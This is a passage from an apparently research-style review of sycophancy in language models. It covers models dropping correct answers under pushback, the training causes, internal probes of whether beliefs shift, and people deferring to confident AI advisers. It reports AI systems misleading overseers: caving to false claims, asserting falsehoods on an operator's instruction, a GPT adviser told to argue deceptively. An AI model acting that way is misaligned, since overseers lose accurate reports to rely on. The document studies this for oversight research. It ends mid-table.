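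Some newer tests account for this. According to *FIGS* (2026), SycoBench-600 varies whether the user expresses doubt, claims authority or suggests a specific wrong answer, and reports how often a model gives in and how selectively it corrects itself. But most of its items have only one turn, so pressure can't build up in them.

How much a model should lower its confidence after an objection also depends on who is objecting. Suppose an overseer disputes 60% of an agent's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. She is then three times as likely to object when the agent is wrong as when it is right. An agent that was 60% sure of a yes-or-no answer should drop to 33% and switch. An agent that was 95% sure should drop only to 86%, report the lower confidence, and keep its answer.

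In the experiments, an objection follows every answer, so it gives no information about whether the answer is correct, but nobody tells the model this. Models may give in partly out of a habit that would work well with people who object mainly to mistakes. If so, experimental rates of giving in may overstate the harm in ordinary use.

That defense works best for answers the model was unsure of, but models also give up answers they seemed sure of. With full replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3% of the right answers it had given at least a 90% probability, close to its overall rate of 13.6%. OLMo-2 dropped 12.8% of its equally confident right answers. A well-calibrated agent that started at 90% would still be at 75% after an objection from an overseer like the one above. These small models may have been less reliable than their probabilities suggested, which would justify part of the caving, but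 probably not all of it.

An overseer who doubts a correct answer is also badly placed to notice the harm when the model retracts it, because the retraction gives her the answer she expected. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* points out that she is the person least able to see that the retraction is wrong.

### Longer dialogues and agent-style loops

Findings from 2026 on the effects of longer conversations are mixed. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. The model first chooses between the right diagnosis and a wrong one. Each later turn adds another wrong diagnosis, and the model can keep its choice or switch. Nobody insists on any of the answers, so the pressure is milder than an ordinary objection.

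Most models still did worse than when they saw all the options at once. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 14 of the 17 models lost accuracy, and the average loss across all 17 was 16 points. One model, Qwen 3 32B, lost 40 to 60 points on every question set and fell below chance. The score can only fall as the conversation goes on, because a question counts as lost as soon as the model switches. The comparison with seeing all the options at once is therefore more informative than the downward curve.

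The models had more trouble when the right response was to reject every suggestion. Guo and colleagues removed the correct diagnosis, making "none of the above" the right answer, and again introduced wrong diagnoses one at a time. On a set of difficult published cases, GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost 29.5 points defending "none of the above", compared with 2.3 points defending correct diagnoses.

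In a further test, the models rejected one wrong diagnosis and then heard a second suggestion, which was sometimes right. When they abandoned the answer "none of the above", they often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. In the overseer's calculation, that is a likelihood ratio of about 1, so accepting a suggestion is little or no evidence that it is right. The same might be true if the file-clearing agent couldn't explain why some backups had vanished and then accepted the overseer's guess.

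Adding more turns of pressure can make a model's reasoning more or less sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text. Pressure over several turns made their written reasoning more sycophantic on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, but less so on the other question sets. For Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were about 41 times as high with a single turn as with several. A longer conversation can give a model more chances to notice that the user is wrong, as well as more chances to give way. The benchmark in *SPINE* runs for up to 25 turns, and each new challenge responds to the model's last reply. This is closer to how a determined overseer would argue than a list of stock phrases.

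Agents are also routinely asked to reconsider during a task, such as at checkpoints and in rounds of revision. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, simulated these requests with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In separate runs, it then decided again after a neutral "Are you sure?", after the user asserted the opposite verdict, or after listing reasons for and against.

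The models changed between 4% and 11% of their verdicts after the neutral question, and between 15% and 34% after the user contradicted them. Average accuracy fell from 60.4% with no follow-up to 54.2% after the contradiction, and to about 57% when the models listed reasons on both sides without any user disagreeing. Models trained to reason were less inclined to call reviews genuine at first, but contradiction moved them towards that verdict about as much as it moved the others.

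Jittham's figures aren't quite consistent. On average, 19.4% of all verdicts went from right to wrong after a contradiction and 6.1% went from wrong to right. That implies accuracy fell by about 13 points, twice the reported 6.3. If the counts of changes are correct, models abandoned about 32% of their right verdicts and corrected about 15% of their wrong ones. If the accuracy figures are correct, and about a quarter of verdicts changed in total, those rates were roughly 26% and 24%. The likelihood ratio is below 1 in both cases, so a model's switch to the user's side gave an overseer no reason to think the user was right.

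Several features of the study limit how far this applies to real agents. The models used no tools and had no task beyond giving verdicts. Fake reviews are hard to spot, and people do only slightly better than chance. The prompt also asked for one-word verdicts, a format that hid self-correction well in Lee's experiments. The format can't fully explain the dropped verdicts, because OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 reasoned before answering and still dropped many correct ones. Jittham also notes that all six models are behind the current frontier.

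### Evidence on current models

Most of the rates measured so far come from small or superseded models and should not be taken to describe the agents that companies now use. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) makes the broadest recent comparison, covering 106 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1. It measures agreement in a single turn, before any pushback, on choices such as what to name a cat or which job to take.

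Older models tended to agree slightly more when a user added "right?" to a suggestion than when the user asked a neutral question. In five of six model families, the newest releases do the opposite. Adding "right?" lowers agreement by 28 points for GPT-6.1 and by 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On this evidence, newer models agree less when a user seems to be seeking approval.

But the wariness depends heavily on the phrasing. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. One of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after the settled choice. Nearly every model also agreed more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with a confident "right?". Parikh warns that if developers trained models to resist one form of leading question, a test using that form would show the problem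 as fixed even if the models still deferred to a tentative user.

Parikh's choices have no correct answer, so the study can't show how often a model drops one. If someone has settled on a name, that is also a fair reason to think it suits them. The results do show that a model's improvement on one phrasing is weak evidence of how it will respond to another, and an overseer will use many phrasings in a conversation.

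Developers publish some of their own results, mostly as comparisons between models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to discouraging or dismissive replies. Anthropic's expert testers noted a tendency to "sycophantic agreement under pushback" in the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, according to the news article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). But that model's overall sycophancy scores were similar to those of earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and better than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. A model can score well on average across many kinds of conversation and still be weak in the kind an overseer is about to have.

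Anthropic has also studied real conversations. In posts reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, the company describes Claude as most sycophantic when users push back. On relationship advice, Claude's sycophancy rate halved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and halved again in Mythos Preview. The test was demanding because it used conversations in which Claude had already been sycophantic. It may also exaggerate the improvement in newer models, since those conversations were their predecessors' failures.

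Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's broader behavioral audit, in which one AI model puts the new model through about 4,100 simulated sessions and another scores its behavior on several dozen traits. Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the testers wrote. An overseer can therefore use a lower sycophancy score to infer that a new agent is less sycophantic than the old one, but not to estimate how often it would abandon a correct answer.

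The system card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Pressure here means an instruction from whoever sets the model up to assert something it knows to be false. The model complies more often when the falsehood seems fairly harmless. Such an instruction is different from a user's objection, but an overseer might be relying on an agent that somebody else has instructed.

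Anthropic lists very long interactions among the audit's blind spots, since it may take many turns to talk a model into something it shouldn't do. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best audit scores of any model so far and wider testing on longer tasks and on scenarios modeled on real incidents. Those scores cover many kinds of misbehavior at once, so they don't show how Opus 5.5 responds when an overseer tells it for the fifth time, without giving a reason, that the folder isn't safe to delete.

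## Why models yield

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like agreement and developers train models to give people what they like. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example conversations, and continues with *preference training*, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer answers that agree with the user, the model learns to agree.

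There is good evidence that models yield to users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues analyzed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

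Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. In their idealized version of preference training, the probability of each response grows in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is the reward that the raters' choices imply and *β* is the strength of the training. Write *m* for the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the untrained model's responses of one kind. Their result can then take this form:

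$$\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{trained}}(\text{correct})}=\frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{correct})}\times\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}.$$

This looks like Bayes' rule, with the raters' taste in place of the likelihood ratio. If the last fraction is 2, a model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before preference training will agree with 33% afterward, but one that agreed with 1% will agree with only about 2%. Preference training therefore does little damage where the model was already confident regardless of what the user thought. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that agreeing and correcting answers often received different rewards, and that this difference changed the model's behavior in every setup they tried.

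### What each stage of training adds

If preference training were the whole cause, base models would rarely yield. Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' opinions and that preference training made no difference. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

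Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suspected that such studies were measuring two different behaviors. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they tested 13 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints had 7 or 8 billion parameters each and came from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

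They gave each checkpoint multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option, first with the question alone and then with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front of it. Let *â* be the model's own answer, *x* the option the sentence names, *p*₀ the probabilities without the sentence and *pₛ* the probabilities with it. The *gap* is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the named option, and the *push* is how much of that lead the sentence removes:

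$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{gap}_s=\log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}_s.$$

A *flip* occurs when the named option becomes the model's answer. It must then be at least as probable as *â*, so gapₛ is zero or negative, and

$$\text{flip}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{push}\ge\text{gap}_0.$$

The reverse doesn't always hold, because a third option could come out on top.

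Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to its own answer and 10% to option B, a ratio of 8 to 1. A user suggests B, and the probabilities become 50% and 40%, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. The suggestion had the same effect as evidence for B with a likelihood ratio of 6.4, but the model kept its answer. If the probabilities had started at 50% and 30%, a suggestion with the same effect would have made the model switch to B.

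A low flip rate can mean either that suggestions barely move a model or that its original answer started with a large lead. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When the suggestion came with the question, the post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion moved them at least as much. Their larger leads also made their wrong answers harder to correct.

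Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. A professor's opinion moved them more than the opinion of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons for each released model and its base model on each question set, and the direction of the difference matched between the two models in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this effect isn't deference, because just writing "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement.

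When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models kept most of their correct answers, and almost all of the fifth they held most firmly. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

Naming an alternative flipped more answers. "I think the answer is X" flipped 12% to 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came with the question, and 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. Models often gave up even firm answers. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training, and the released Mistral and Llama models gave up nearly all of theirs. Only Qwen2.5 differed, giving up almost all of its least firm answers but about a quarter of its firmest.

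*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that yielding and resisting both come from one belief-updating mechanism, which depends on how far a view is from the model's own and on who holds it. This fits the base models' ranking of sources fairly well. It fits less well with models that abandon firmly and loosely held answers equally often, a pattern Yao and colleagues call compliance, because the same evidence should overturn fewer of the firmly held ones.

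In tests by Yao and colleagues, Tülu 3 gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, yielding increased at every stage of post-training. These results also complicate the usual explanation, that preference training teaches models to yield. Preference training may still amplify sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues argue, but it normally starts from a fine-tuned model that has already learned to give in. The example conversations used for fine-tuning may show assistants apologizing and backing down. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible, and their models had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to reconsider.

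### Whether the model can check the claim

Newer models with room to write seem much better at sticking to correct answers under pressure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. A user asked a question and then pressed for a particular answer over three more turns. For questions with a known answer, the user always pressed for a wrong one.

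The researchers tested how much it matters whether a claim is hard to check. They used logic puzzles in which, for example, the question is which pet the Dane owns and the user insists it is the dog. Sometimes a single clue rules out the user's answer. In other cases the model has to combine at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, a minimum computed with a solver. Each puzzle had one easy and one hard question, so both used the same list of clues.

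With their reasoning modes off, the models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations about the easy questions, 29.7% of those about the hard ones, and 1.3% of those about plain facts. On the hard puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time on problems they usually got wrong before any pressure, and 3.5% of the time on problems they usually solved. Turning reasoning up to the maximum reduced the rate on those puzzles to zero in both models tested, from 19.2% in one and 12.5% in the other.

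Much of the yielding in recent models comes from not knowing the answer. A model that can't solve a problem has no correct answer to give up, but its agreement can still mislead an overseer, who will probably assume that it checked her claim. If she tells the file-clearing agent that a backup failed last month, and the agent has no record of that backup, its agreement may mean only that it found nothing to contradict her.

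The style of pressure hardly mattered. Models yielded to plain repetition in 15.0% of conversations, and slightly less often to appeals to authority, fallacies and displays of emotion. An overseer can therefore get false agreement just by repeating a claim, without being manipulative.

On questions with no answer to look up, how often models agreed with users varied by topic. Models endorsed the user's side in 13.1% of conversations about contested policies, where their training encourages neutrality, and in 77.0% of those about personal choices. Some of the agreement about personal choices is reasonable, because people are entitled to make their own. Whether an agent should keep running is partly a factual question and partly a judgment about acceptable risk, and Yang and colleagues' results give little reason to expect models to be equally firm on both.

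### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Models can also cling to their answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines why models do both. The researchers asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what a second model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. They had invented the second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

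The researchers also varied whether the first model could see its own earlier answer. In half of the conditions, they replaced that answer with "xx". A language model has access only to the text it is given, so it then had no record of its choice, but the researchers still knew how confident it had been. No experiment on people could erase the memory of a choice while keeping a measure of the confidence behind it.

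The researchers compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer, who starts with the model's initial confidence and updates on the advice. Suppose the model is 80% sure, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The observer multiplies the initial odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7 to get 12 to 7, which is a confidence of 63%, so it keeps the answer. If the adviser had agreed, the observer's confidence would have risen to 90%.

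When its own answer was hidden, the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, moved on average 2.58 times as far as the observer's after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. At those rates, opposing advice would lower the confidence of the model in the example to about 37% instead of 63%, and it would change its answer. Supporting advice would raise its confidence to 91% instead of 90%. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance on a two-option question, Gemma still changed its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

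Opposing advice changed the model's answer 85% of the time when the model could not see that answer and 39% of the time when it could. When the adviser gave no answer, a model that could see its own answer never switched and became more confident, although it had learned nothing new.

Kumaran and colleagues used an easy task, picking the even number out of two, to rule out simple copying. When they secretly replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, the model changed it about three quarters of the time. The model's tendency to keep the visible answer also disappeared when they told it that the answer came from another model, so the tendency seems to depend on the answer being the model's own.

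Both biases can occur together because they affect different steps. Seeing its own answer first raises the model's confidence too much, and disagreement then lowers it too much. After the researchers subtracted the first effect, opposing advice still moved the model about twice as far as it would move the ideal observer. After opposing advice, the model's confidence was on average 30 points too low when its answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible. The errors partly cancel, so an agent that seems to respond sensibly to one objection may be making two mistakes of similar size.

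Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may have made models too deferential, but they doubt that sycophancy alone explains their results. They would expect a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. The advice also came from another model, so there was no user opinion to defer to.

Who disagrees with the model may matter a great deal. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, a user's suggestion was more effective after the model had committed to an answer, which suggests that seeing its own answer does not always protect a model. The user gave no accuracy figure. Neither study tested current models, but an overseer should probably not count on an agent to keep to its first answer when she objects.

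### Which updates are warranted

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate the right response because they had set the adviser's accuracy themselves. An overseer's objection comes with no stated accuracy. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) address this by asking the model for the numbers and checking whether they are consistent with each other.

Let *X* be the claim that a folder is safe to delete and *E* the discovery that a backup log lists its files. The method asks the model how probable *X* is, how probable *E* would be if *X* were true and if it were false, and how probable *X* is given *E*. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers imply what the fourth should be. If the first three are 50%, 80% and 20%, the fourth should be 80%. A model that answers 95% has updated more than its first three answers justify. Nobody needs to know whether the folder is actually safe, so the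 test also works on moral questions and forecasts. It can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong.

Atwell and colleagues asked for the final probability in three ways to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to an opinion. They asked once without mentioning anyone's opinion, once stating that a named third person believed *X*, and once stating that the user believed it. Moving somewhat towards the third person's view may be reasonable, so they count as sycophancy only the additional movement when the user holds the same opinion.

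They tried this on moral judgments, judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures, and predictions of how conversations would end. The table shows their results converted into multipliers on the odds of *X*, where 1 means no effect.

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Further effect if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
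| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

All six models gave extra weight to the user's opinion, but the amount varied widely. Starting from even odds, the smallest model would have moved to 76% just because the user held the view, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have moved to 52%. GPT-4o mini moved about as far in total as some more sycophantic models, but mostly because it gave weight to anyone's opinion.

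One could object that users often know more than a named stranger. This matters little in BASIL's tasks, where nothing suggests that the user has special knowledge. It matters more for an overseer, who may have read the lawyers' order that the agent can't see. The agent would then be right to give her opinion some extra weight, and BASIL would wrongly count this as sycophancy.

Sycophancy sometimes brought a model's estimate closer to its own Bayesian answer. Hearing that the user believed *X* usually had this effect when the model had updated too little towards *X*, but usually took it further from that answer when it had already updated too far. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason. An overseer who nudges an overcautious agent towards a better estimate hasn't improved its judgment, and the same nudge would do harm if the agent were already too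 confident.

### Does the belief change, or only the statement?

Atwell and colleagues call a model's stated probabilities "behavioral commitments" and make no claim about what goes on inside the model. For an overseer, it matters whether an agent's internal assessment matches what it says. If the agent says "Agreed" while still internally representing her claim as false, the information she needs exists but is missing from its answer. If its internal assessment has changed too, the agent would mislead her even if it reported that assessment honestly.

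Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the first possibility. Pandey examined *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Many of the heads that responded most to a false statement on its own also responded most when a user asserted something false.

Silencing those shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging statements on their own barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to reduce agreement with false beliefs but aren't needed to recognize what is true. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B further to produce Llama 3.3, sycophancy fell to about a tenth of its former level, but the shared heads remained. Pandey concludes that the models register the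 error and agree anyway.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, give a different account of what happens when a user names an answer. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. The researchers copied internal activity, one layer at a time, from a run in which the model answered correctly into a run in which a user's wrong opinion had led to a wrong answer. They checked whether this restored the correct answer.

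In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. The opinion apparently influences which answer the model retrieves, rather than overruling one it has already retrieved. Disabling a few of the early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the model's sycophancy and barely reduced its accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the heads Pandey found respond more to whether a claim is true than to the user's opinion. If so, the two results are compatible, because a model could carry a signal that a claim is false and still retrieve the answer the user suggested.

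A bare "Are you sure?" worked through a largely different set of attention heads. Several of these heads carried the original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. An overseer who only expresses doubt may therefore get a retraction from an agent that still has the right answer internally. If she states her own answer, the agent may start its search from that answer, and any reasons it then gives could look like independent support. So far this evidence comes from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

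The two kinds of objection also affect behavior differently. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it initially got 119 right and 81 wrong. After an empty challenge, it dropped 71 of the right answers and corrected only 12 of the wrong ones. When the user stated the correct answer, it corrected 57 of the 81 wrong answers. When the user stated a plausible wrong answer, it dropped 77 of the 119 right ones.

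Those last two results work out to a correction rate of 70% and a cave rate of 65%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. By that measure, the model's agreement with a stated answer was almost no evidence that the answer was right. When the user also said that the model was wrong, it accepted 80% of the corrections and gave up only 25% of its right answers, a ratio of about 3.2. It isn't clear why the blunter message raised the ratio.

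Tran also tracked four signals that researchers treat as measures of confidence: the confidence the model stated, the probability it gave to the words of its answer, the output of a *probe* (a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity), and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. If all four measured a single belief, they should have risen and fallen together.

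None of the signals clearly showed a hidden disagreement, though the fourth came closest. When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose from 60% to 85%, but the model's stated confidence fell. When the user asked the model to answer again and it repeated a mistake, the probe's output rose sharply, so the probe seemed to track whichever answer the model kept. The fourth signal was the probability the model gave to "true". On the 30 questions where the user talked the model out of a right answer, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. It must therefore have ended at about 0.15 or lower on average, so the model was rejecting answers it had just given.

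This exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B, although the signals also diverged in other models. Most of Tran's comparisons were exploratory. The pattern still shows why an overseer shouldn't rely on an agent's stated confidence. At the start, this model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model's internal assessment of what is true can also change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations in which an AI gradually took on a role. In one, it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

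By the end of the conversation, the model's internal activity represented false answers about the topic as true and true ones as false, while basic science facts were mostly unaffected. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a direction in that activity that still separated true answers from false ones when they told the model to answer everything backwards. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to cause the reversal. A story clearly labeled as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

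These were elaborate role-plays, and nobody in them insisted that a folder was unsafe. The model may have been representing what its character would consider true. But if a long argument with an overseer had a similar effect, a truth probe set up before the conversation could classify the agent's agreement as sincere. If the overseer then asked whether the agent really agreed, its yes would match its internal state but give her no evidence about the folder beyond her own objections.

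## When people defer to a confident AI

An overseer can give up a correct view as easily as an agent can, as happened with the overseer who half remembered a failed backup. Researchers usually study this kind of deference by having a person answer a question, hear an adviser's answer, and then answer again.

Someone who ends up agreeing with an AI system may have agreed with it before seeing its answer, so measuring deference requires knowing the person's first answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI adviser that was right 70% of the time then gave its prediction with a short explanation. People's final answers matched the adviser's in 86% of cases, but many of those people had already given the same answer before seeing it. When their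 first answer differed from the adviser's, people switched to the adviser's answer 54% of the time.

Switching answers can fix a mistake or cause one, so Tsuchiya and Baba separately measure how often people correct a wrong answer after good advice and how often they abandon a right answer after bad advice. These rates correspond to a model's correction rate and cave rate, and their ratio is again the likelihood ratio of a switch. The table shows the results for predicting income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed dater would want to see someone again.

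| Prediction | Switched when the adviser was right | Switched when the adviser was wrong | Likelihood ratio of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% | 51% | 1.2 |
| Reoffending | 36% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Dating | 42% | 44% | 1.0 |

The ratios are rough because they come from averages over people. But none is far above 1, so when these people changed their minds to agree with the adviser, that was little evidence that the adviser was right.

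### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the evidence on doctors and traces the idea to aviation research. Sánchez thinks the clearest medical estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image had a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

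Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The effect would probably differ in size in real clinics, because Dratsch and colleagues wrote the suggestions themselves, with far more errors than a product in clinical use would make, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

People may defer to human experts as much as they do to AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses about equally either way.

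A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten readers from British breast-screening programs examined 60 cases with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers the system missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the system and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases with errors. If the result holds more widely, an overseer may look less carefully at a folder because the agent has not flagged it.

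Knowing about the problem doesn't reliably prevent it. In another trial, 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six cases. Those whose model gave seriously wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model didn't. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse.

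### Learning whom to trust

Unlike a suggested grade on a scan, a language model can respond to objections. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed to say false things.

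The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the adviser persuaded 95% of them if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students had clearly learned from the adviser's record, but most still followed one that had just been wrong four times in a row.

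Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 other students who never learned the correct answers. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, so their track records no longer made a difference.

Experiment 3 was a harder test, in which the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer on it. With feedback, an adviser that had been right until then persuaded 67% of the students, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That ten-point gap could easily be chance, but nearly half of the students who had a consistently wrong adviser and no feedback gave up an answer they had been about 95% sure of.

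Conversation itself made the advice more persuasive. Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. Hints changed 17% of final answers, while conversations changed 42%.

Experiment 4 recruited adults online, gave them all feedback, and compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the human advisers in 65%. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right until then and 55% if it had been right half the time. The human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, so a good record helped them little. Jones and colleagues suspect that some human advisers explained even correct answers badly.

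In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with their AI adviser, GPT-5, switched to its answer. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust the adviser as it proved reliable, but trust started high and mostly changed only when feedback showed that the adviser had been wrong.

In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people without feedback accepted 81% of the true claims they had disagreed with and 48% of the false ones, so they did notice some difference. Yet the students who had resisted several false claims were no more skeptical of the adviser in the fifth conversation. In Experiment 2, students followed the consistently wrong adviser and the consistently right one equally, although they later rated the wrong one as wrong more often. An overseer might likewise catch an agent in several small errors and still give its next claim as much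 weight as before.

The people who did learn that the AI adviser was unreliable couldn't tell why. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following an instruction to mislead them. In fact, it had been given such an instruction and could have answered correctly without it.

People who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat better at resisting the adviser, but those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not. The adviser succeeded more often when it flattered the participant in its first message, but the flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

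### What a person's change of mind is worth

A reviewer who reads the transcript of a shutdown conversation may see that the agent changed the overseer's mind and want to know what that implies. Experiment 1 gives a discouraging answer. In the final conversations, the adviser persuaded 76% of students when its claim was true and 82% when it was false. The likelihood ratio of being persuaded is therefore

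$$\frac{P(\text{persuaded}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{persuaded}\mid\text{claim false})}=\frac{0.76}{0.82}\approx0.93.$$

A reviewer who gave the adviser's claim even odds of being true would lower that to 48% on learning that the student had accepted it. The difference between the acceptance rates for true claims (76%) and false claims (82%) isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that false claims are more convincing. The ratio of the two rates is best read as close to 1, which means the student's agreement was almost no evidence of whether the claim was true.

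The students felt otherwise. Their average confidence on these final questions rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

The table covers only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and its track record was unrelated to whether its current claim was true. The ratios are somewhat better in other parts of the study.

| Conversations | Persuaded by true claims | Persuaded by false claims | Likelihood ratio |
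|---|---|---|---|
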